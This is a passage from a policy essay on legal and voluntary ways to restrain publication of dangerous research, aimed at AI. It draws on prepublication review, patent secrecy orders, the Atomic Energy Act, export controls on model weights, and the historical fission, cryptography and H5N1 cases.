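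Five former employees of intelligence and defense agencies challenged the whole system in 2019, in a case first called *Edgar v. Coats* and now known as *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules were too vague and gave officials too much discretion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Edgar v. Coats* recounts that the trial judge accepted that the rules had deterred the plaintiffs from speaking. He still dismissed the case, because he found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Fourth Circuit agreed in June 2021. The Hill reported that the court's opinion compared review to a funnel, because authors must submit a great deal but agencies may remove only a little. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The plaintiffs had attacked the rules as a whole, which courts discourage,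 so an author challenging a particular refusal might do better.

### How review runs in practice

A CIA regulation requires current and former employees, contractors and anyone else bound by the agency's secrecy agreement to submit for review all intelligence-related material they intend to make public, including speeches. An AI engineer who signs the agreement to read classified reports on foreign hackers would have to submit a later talk about those hackers. The engineer's employer could still publish a training method unrelated to intelligence.

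Review can be slow. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* estimates up to 15 business days for an article, up to 20 for technical items and 30 to 90 for a long manuscript. Ninety business days is more than four months. In 1972, the Fourth Circuit thought the CIA should never need more than thirty days. The DIA also gives official products priority over private ones. An AI researcher who waited four months could easily lose credit for a result to a rival.

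Decisions also vary from agency to agency. Casey (2016) compared the agencies' policies with the experiences of authors who had clashed with reviewers, called the practice "inconsistent at best", and blamed the lack of guidance covering the whole executive branch. In 2017, the House intelligence committee told the Director of National Intelligence to produce more uniform rules, but Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) was still calling for them.

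The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Edgar* described worse problems in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Intelligence Agencies Unconstitutional Censorship Systems*. They said that reviewers had demanded cuts to unclassified material and sometimes seemed to be protecting the government from embarrassment. Timothy Edgar, for example, had to remove material largely about events after he left government. This is the losing side's account, but it fits the reviewers' incentives, because letting a secret through may lead to an inquiry, while cutting too much usually just annoys the author.

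### Secrecy orders on patents

Some laws impose secrecy on people who never agreed to it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defense agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The order binds the inventor until the government withdraws it (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Act also lets inventors claim compensation.

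These orders can cover inventions that the government neither paid for nor owns, a power the Federation of American Scientists called remarkable. In the 1970s the government used it against cryptographers. Few of the orders fall on private inventors, however. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces patent office figures showing that 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024, 356 of them new that year. From 2020 to 2024, the office issued 674 new orders, of which 76, or about 11%, fell on private inventors. In 2024 none did. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of that year's orders, and the National Security Agency requested only two. The latest count comes from a weaker source, a video on patents called *Your patent sucks*, in which a speaker put the total at 6,543 and said that 18 orders fell on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

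Nobody outside the government can tell how many of these orders concern AI, or how officials decide which inventions to restrict. After the 2018 figures appeared, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the government had not released its current criteria. A more serious limit is that the Act applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. A company that publishes its method in a conference paper without applying for a patent gives the patent office nothing to review, so the Act restrains developers that want to own their methods more than those willing to give them away.

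### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear explosive material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Data can fall under this definition without an official classifying it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has created Restricted Data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The government can ask a court to block disclosure, and can prosecute anyone who discloses the data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

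The government has applied this rule to commercial research. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a process an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers.

The rule's main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, and the government sued. In March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case because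 the Pentagon Papers were historical, and because this time a statute allowed the government to seek an injunction.

The order lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found weapons reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The appeals court never decided whether Congress can make information secret from the moment a private person creates it.

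Under the five conditions, the government had a fairly clear trigger and a severe penalty, and the magazine could not change the rule. But the rule failed on coverage, because the injunction bound one magazine while anyone with patience and a good library could repeat the work. By suing, the government also signalled that Morland was close to right, which made others more eager to try. An AI method that several laboratories are about to find would be at least as hard to contain. Still, the injunction delayed Morland's article by half a year, and sometimes restraint only needs to achieve a delay.

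### Why export controls usually stop at publication

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An employer may need a licence before an engineer explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. But the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations exclude unclassified technology and software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. A company may therefore need a licence to explain a method to one foreigner but not to publish it. The exclusion also lets a researcher send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign journal if the aim is to publish it.

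Encryption software was long an exception, and a lawsuit over it explains much of the government's later caution. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the text that programmers write. The State Department told him he needed a licence because the law then classed such software as a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995. During the case, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, whose rules let people export source code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk.

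In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the government's licensing rule for encryption was a prior restraint on speech. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, without a firm deadline or review by a court. The judges stressed that they were not calling all software speech. The full court withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, so the ruling binds no court. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the court could rehear it. However, another federal appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

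The Commerce Department followed this approach when it first tried to control model weights. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each more powerful open release would have raised the threshold for requiring a licence. A company could thus have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights, which is what publication restraint is meant to prevent. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

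But the department can narrow the exclusion, because it is a regulation. It did so in 2020 for files that let a machine produce the main part of a gun. Those files remain controlled even when someone posts them online. Model weights resemble those files more than a paper, since a computer can run them directly.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The ministry would ban some exports outright, including the core technology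 of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or academic papers have already made public. Under the American exclusion, publishing new technology also takes it out of the controls, but a developer in China may have to go through the controls before publishing. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer needs a licence before a new open release of restricted technology. Exporters already had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-affiliated account that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration within a week to release models openly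 and license them abroad. If the final rules keep this design, they will come closer to compulsory clearance of model weights than anything in the American export rules of 2025. Beijing could still approve a dangerous release that it thought would help Chinese industry.

### What could reach privately funded AI research

| Legal power | Reach into research a company pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Secrecy agreement | Staff who accept access to classified information, on subjects the agreement covers |
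| Invention Secrecy Act | Methods for which the company seeks a patent |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information, probably including a model's output |
| US export controls | Unpublished weights and methods, if the government lists them |
| China's draft controls | New releases of listed technology by Chinese developers |

The Atomic Energy Act is the only American law discussed here that could stop a company from publishing its own finding if the company has signed no agreement and applied for no patent. If a developer tested whether its model could design a nuclear weapon and the model produced a workable design, that design would probably be Restricted Data under the Act, even if no one at the company had ever seen classified information. No comparable rule covers a model's discoveries about pathogens, software flaws or encryption, or the training methods that make such discoveries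 possible.

Congress could pass a law requiring researchers to clear AI papers before publication, but a general requirement would be a prior restraint on people who had never agreed to it, and courts presume such restraints are invalid. Any version, including the clearance rules under discussion in 2026, would have to cover something much narrower than "dangerous AI research". It would also need a short deadline and quick access to a judge, which the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Even then, the outcome would be uncertain, since the *Progressive* case ended without an appeals ruling. Model weights are probably easier to control than papers. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because people read it to learn ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way, though no court has settled the point.

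Outsiders can more easily bind a developer that wants to be bound, because it can consent. Consent distinguished Marchetti from the newspapers that printed the Pentagon Papers. But consent has limits when the promise is made to the government. The Fourth Circuit would not let the CIA suppress unclassified information about itself, even with a signed agreement. The defense procurement clause does restrict the release of unclassified information, but only about work the government has bought. A court might therefore enforce a company's promise to submit all its AI papers to an agency, but not let the agency block publication of the unclassified ones.

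A promise to a private body would face fewer constitutional objections. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect two newspapers from a damages claim by a source whose name they had printed after promising to keep it secret. An AI company could agree with a university or an insurer to submit its papers for review and to pay a stated sum for each one it published without approval. But export rules exclude fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it, so a company that gives an outsider a veto may need licences to discuss controlled technology with its own foreign staff.

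## What happened when physicists and cryptographers let outsiders review their papers?

In 1940, American physicists agreed to show their papers on nuclear fission to reviewers before publication, and in 1981 American cryptographers agreed to do the same with their research on codes. In both cases, the reviewers had no legal power to stop publication. The physicists' reviewers soon kept nearly all important American work on fission out of print. The National Security Agency (NSA), which reviewed the cryptographers' papers, objected to few of them, and authors were free to ignore its objections.

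### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear secrecy before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In 1933 he realised that a chain reaction might release enormous energy if an atom struck by one particle gave off two. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

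In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released more neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, warning that fission might make bombs possible and promising to cable if the New York physicists agreed on any restriction. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission but not that anyone wanted secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

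The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected the main British journals to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold future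 papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot refused for several reasons, according to Weart, who draws on the French group's later recollections. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as he knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If rivals published first, his laboratory might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. Copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had observed the neutrons that the French had found. In his last cable, in early April, Joliot wrote that his opinion was "to publish now".

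Joliot could have reasoned this way even if he preferred that everyone stay silent. The worst outcome for his group was to be the only one withholding results, and he had no assurance that the others would withhold theirs. Fermi's letter, which mentioned competition but not secrecy, can only have made this worse.

After Joliot's refusal, the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to print its papers. On 22 April, *Nature* published a French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart found that this paper led scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to approach their governments about uranium. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) notes that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer, so physicists could not have kept the general idea secret. They could perhaps have kept the measurements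 secret for a while, but one laboratory's refusal was enough to prevent that.

### How Breit's committee worked

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Joliot's group recorded its reactor work in a sealed deposit at the French Academy of Sciences. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to arrange secrecy. He also suggested paying young physicists for papers they withheld, because they had not yet established their reputations. In April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer responded by suggesting that the physicists censor themselves.

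Szilard had already begun with his own work. In a letter of 6 February, Szilard (1940) asked Tate to have the printers hold a manuscript until he telegraphed its release. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that should itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which was used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but he left the decision to others and agreed to delay publication.

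On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two Berkeley scientists who had observed the first step of Turner's process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and did not see what their result meant for fission. Turner had not fully grasped the danger of his own paper either. A promise to withhold dangerous results would not have stopped either paper, because the authors did not recognise the danger, but a reviewer who had read both could have recognised it.

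Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up such a review through the National Research Council, part of the private National Academy of Sciences. The official history of the bomb project, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates his proposal to April 1940. Weart has him writing to journal editors around the beginning of June. Breit later told Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, that he had been a newly elected member of the Academy when he raised the matter. The procedure had four steps:

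1. An editor who received a paper on fission sent it to Breit's subcommittee before printing it.
2. The members passed the paper around by mail and commented on it.
3. If they judged it harmless, the journal could print it. If not, the journal held it, and a limited number of researchers received copies.
4. After the danger had passed, Breit expected to publish the withheld papers with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

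Some editors and scientists were sceptical at first, but they agreed. By then German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission without any government involvement, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

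Authors eventually received credit. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that sought the release of research withheld during the war. That year, the *Physical Review* printed Turner's letter and the first papers on plutonium. Turner had waited nearly six years. Such a wait is long for a researcher looking for a job, which is why Szilard thought young physicists should have money as well as a date stamp.

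### What the secrecy achieved and what it gave away

The best-known claim for the physicists' secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940, Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, also asked him to. German physicists then made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

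Weart says only that publishing the figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and that caution seems right. Secrecy did not cause the German mistake, though a published American figure might have exposed it. In 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the problem to impurities in the carbon, but German reactor work stayed with deuterium. Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have needed a large industrial effort to make a bomb. The secrecy may also have misled an ally. British scientists regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, following the French scientists who had escaped to England.

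Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved less. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a similar way of making a nuclear explosive from uranium-238. According to Weart's chronology, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had also separately worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor could run if they found a suitable moderator.

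The secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue to the American bomb programme. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. They reported this in the *Physical Review*, and no American responded in print. Flerov noticed that fission had disappeared from American journals, inferred that the United States had a secret programme, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The Soviet scientist Igor Golovin called the silence "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that the Americans were building a bomb, according to the physicist Herbert York, whom JF Ptak Science Books quotes. This testimony is third-hand, and Soviet spies also supplied evidence, so the silence was probably one clue among several.

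The clue was easy to find. A wartime item in TIME reported that the National Academy and the Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared monthly instead of twice a month. A reviewer can make such an inference harder by withholding single measurements and allowing harmless papers on the same subject. Breit's committee cleared some papers, but too few to hide the change. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject gives its rivals the same kind of hint.

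### The quarrel between cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps another private for decoding. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, found a practical version, now called RSA. It works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product is very hard.

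The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it worried that published research could lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not read, or show them how to attack American codes. Wallerstein (1982) noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some American code machines dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A published discovery could shorten the useful life of equipment that would take decades to replace.

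In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the professional society to warn that presenting certain papers at a coming symposium might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but a journalist discovered that he worked for the NSA. On their lawyers' advice, the MIT researchers stopped mailing copies of their paper for a while, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

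In 1978, the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy on two inventions. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The patent office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret, and gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

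Inman looked for other ways to control publication. NSA lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but it had little chance in Congress. In a 1979 speech, Inman said that open publication was harming national security. According to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 1994), he also said the NSA would ask for legal powers unless it could reach a satisfactory arrangement with researchers. He also visited Berkeley, where the faculty were suspicious and the two sides talked past each other for an hour. Then a vice chancellor asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if the admiral was telling the truth. The discussion became more practical, and the faculty suggested finding an intermediary that both sides trusted.

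### Voluntary review by the NSA

The intermediary was the American Council on Education, an association of universities. In 1980 it formed the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

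They approved a two-year trial in January 1981. After consulting technical societies, the NSA would announce which subjects interested it. Authors could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any proposed cut or delay as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or accept the result. According to Landau, the NSA did not have to follow the panel's advice either.

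Davida, a member, dissented. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real code systems. Mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries, for example, yet a fast method would break RSA. Davida also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and he cited the Justice Department's view, in a memorandum, that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained researchers' ideas in advance. He wanted the NSA instead to do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Compulsory review never came, perhaps partly because people like Davida opposed it.

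Sources differ on how many papers the NSA reviewed. In 1982 Wallerstein reported that the agency had handled about 46, found national security implications in two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing about two years into the trial, counted 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. They may have counted different things. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so authors seem to have submitted a fair share of them. An NSA spokeswoman said in 1989 that the agency approved about 93% of submissions (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). ACM found that some authors had not published at the NSA's request, but that such requests had been few and had not discouraged research in the long run.

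| Source | Papers submitted | NSA response |
|---|---|---|
| Wallerstein, 1982 | About 46 | Concerns about two, both resolved |
| Landau, about two years into the trial | 35 | "Minor changes" suggested in two |
| Markoff, 1989 | Not given | About 93% approved |
| ACM, 1994 | Not given | A few requests; some authors did not publish |

These numbers may be low because few papers were dangerous, because the NSA held back objections to keep researchers' goodwill, or because authors who expected trouble didn't send their papers. If the last is true, the published approval rate is meaningless as a measure of safety. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that simultaneous submission left it little time to respond.

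MIT had meanwhile insisted on a weaker form of review. The National Science Foundation added a condition to Adleman's grant that let it hold potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days. When it offered Rivest similar terms, MIT objected, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. This practice warned the government about papers but didn't let it control when they were published. The two sides negotiated new wording.

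A dispute at Xerox showed that a reviewer could do little once a manuscript had circulated. Ralph Merkle, a Xerox computer scientist, wrote a paper on fast encryption, and the company showed it to officials while seeking an export licence. Xerox executives said the NSA preferred that they not publish it, but Xerox denied that NSA pressure was why it had not done so. The agency said it had no record of a review. Merkle had sent the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant. In 1989 Gilmore sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites. According to Markoff, Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue him.

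The two-year trial had no clear end. It was still running in 1994, according to ACM, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described it as still in effect. It seems to have lapsed gradually after that as the case for it weakened. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser export rules for cryptography, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

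### Britain's secret and the problem of rediscovery

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, proposed public-key cryptography in 1970, before Diffie and Hellman, and called it "non-secret encryption". His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a method much like RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's way of agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but outsiders independently arrived at the basic idea within about six years of Ellis's proposal and at a practical system within about four years of Cocks's.

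The agencies also made little use of their lead. The NSA knew of the British work, but its staff doubted that factoring would remain hard, found the keys inconveniently long, and worried that an impostor could send messages under a false name. Diffie and Hellman's paper also introduced digital signatures, which help with the last problem. Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that their ideas now underlie most security protocols in regular use. GCHQ therefore delayed a discovery that had large civilian benefits but could also help foreign governments hide their messages.

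A simple model shows what determines the length of such a delay. Suppose that n other groups could make the same discovery, that each makes it at an average rate of λ times a year, and that c of them would also withhold it. If the groups work independently, the expected time T until one of the remaining groups finds and publishes it is

```
T = 1 / ((n − c)λ)
```

The following figures are invented, with n = 20 and λ = 0.1 a year:

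| Groups that would also withhold, c | Expected delay before someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year |
| 18 | 5 years |
| 19 | 10 years |

Persuading the first ten groups delays the discovery by six months, while persuading the nineteenth adds five years. This is why Joliot's refusal mattered so much, and why restraint by half a field achieves little. The model probably overestimates these delays, because groups read the same papers and tend to reach the next step at about the same time, as Columbia and Paris did in March 1939. Even a delay of a few months can be useful, though, if people spend it repairing whatever the discovery would break.

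### Why the physicists withheld more

Breit's system met most of the five conditions for an outside commitment, at least within the United States. The NSA's met few of them.

| Condition | Fission, from 1940 | Cryptography, from 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger for review | Any paper on fission | Subjects named by the NSA |
| Observer who can see a breach | Editors, who received every manuscript | The NSA, but only after publication if the author had not submitted |
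| Penalty larger than the gain | No publication in the journal, and colleagues' disapproval | None |
| No power for the author to amend alone | Met, while editors cooperated | Not met: authors could ignore the NSA |
| Coverage of everyone able to publish | American journals, with wartime secrecy in Britain, France and Germany; not the Soviet Union | Willing American authors |

War is the most obvious explanation for the difference, and good evidence supports it. Many of the physicists who failed to agree in April 1939 accepted stricter control in June 1940, when France was falling but the physics had not changed much. British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, without Breit's committee. But fear of Germany may not explain everything, because Breit also had better institutional standing than Szilard, who had no job or official position in 1939.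 The cryptographers had no comparable emergency, and the NSA could not describe the danger without revealing what it could and could not decode. Hellman had once asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, and they would not tell him.

Control of the journals also mattered a great deal. Tate's office handled nearly every important American physics paper, so persuading a few editors bound hundreds of authors, including those who had never heard of Szilard. In cryptography, by contrast, the Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had, and the American Mathematical Society only publicised the agency's requests, according to Landau. By 1989 Gilmore could publish without a journal. An AI company today can post a paper or model weights on its own website, so journal editors could not control the publication of AI research the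 way Tate controlled the publication of fission research.

The size of the field explains less, because both fields were small. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. Small size probably made both systems workable, and Wallerstein warned that the NSA's task would be much harder in a larger field. He also thought cryptography was unusual because the NSA had technical skill and very few papers interfered with its work.

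The reviewers' reputations also differed. Breit's reviewers were fellow physicists, some of whom were withholding their own papers. Cryptographers knew the NSA from Meyer's letter and the secrecy orders, and many suspected it of having weakened the government's encryption standard. The agency gained some trust over time. According to ACM, the NSA apparently helped Shamir and his colleagues get a secrecy order on one of their patent applications lifted. But it gained that trust largely by objecting to few papers, so the trust does not show that authors would have accepted a stricter reviewer. The agency's reputation is relevant to AI because its director now decides which models the government's voluntary framework covers.

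Commercial demand worked against secrecy in both cases. Joliot wanted money for nuclear power in 1939, but nobody could yet sell a reactor. By the 1970s, banks needed encryption to protect transactions. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, predicted that private demand would grow and recommended keeping restrictions on private companies to a minimum. Secrecy also left Americans open to eavesdropping. According to Landau, intercepted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. Publishing better codes made some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read, but it also helped protect calls like those.

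## How well have funders, advisory boards and journals restrained dangerous biology papers?

The NSA could ask cryptographers to hold back a paper, but it had nothing to take away from anyone who refused. Governments have more leverage over biologists because they fund much of the research on dangerous germs and can attach conditions to the money. The United States had few such conditions in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on how a deadly bird flu could spread through the air.

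### The H5N1 experiments

By 2011, the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams wanted to know whether it could acquire that ability. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. They worked with ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier's team altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's combined it with H1N1, another flu strain. Both viruses spread between ferrets through the air. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects.

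Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government and has no legal power over publication. Its members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. On 20 December the government sent this advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. In NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), officials also promised a secure way to give the missing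 details to people with a legitimate need for them.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause on any work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause and ended it after a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). A small field under public pressure can evidently coordinate quickly. But the moratorium restricted new experiments, not papers already written, and the researchers themselves decided when to lift it.

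The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority on Fouchier's paper thought his mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did, and that the altered virus looked as harmful as natural H5N1. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and people. The minority answered that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain in time.

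Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, accused NIH officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. NIH replied that it had sought the most rigorous review possible, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), published by CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directs. NIH had funded the research and also helped organise the review; later US rules moved such decisions above the funding agency. NIH accepted the board's advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

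### Why redaction failed

The board had better information in March than in December, which may explain some of the changed votes. But it also had no workable way to have only part of the research published. The secure channel that NIH had promised still did not exist three months later, and both sides of the board said one was critically needed.

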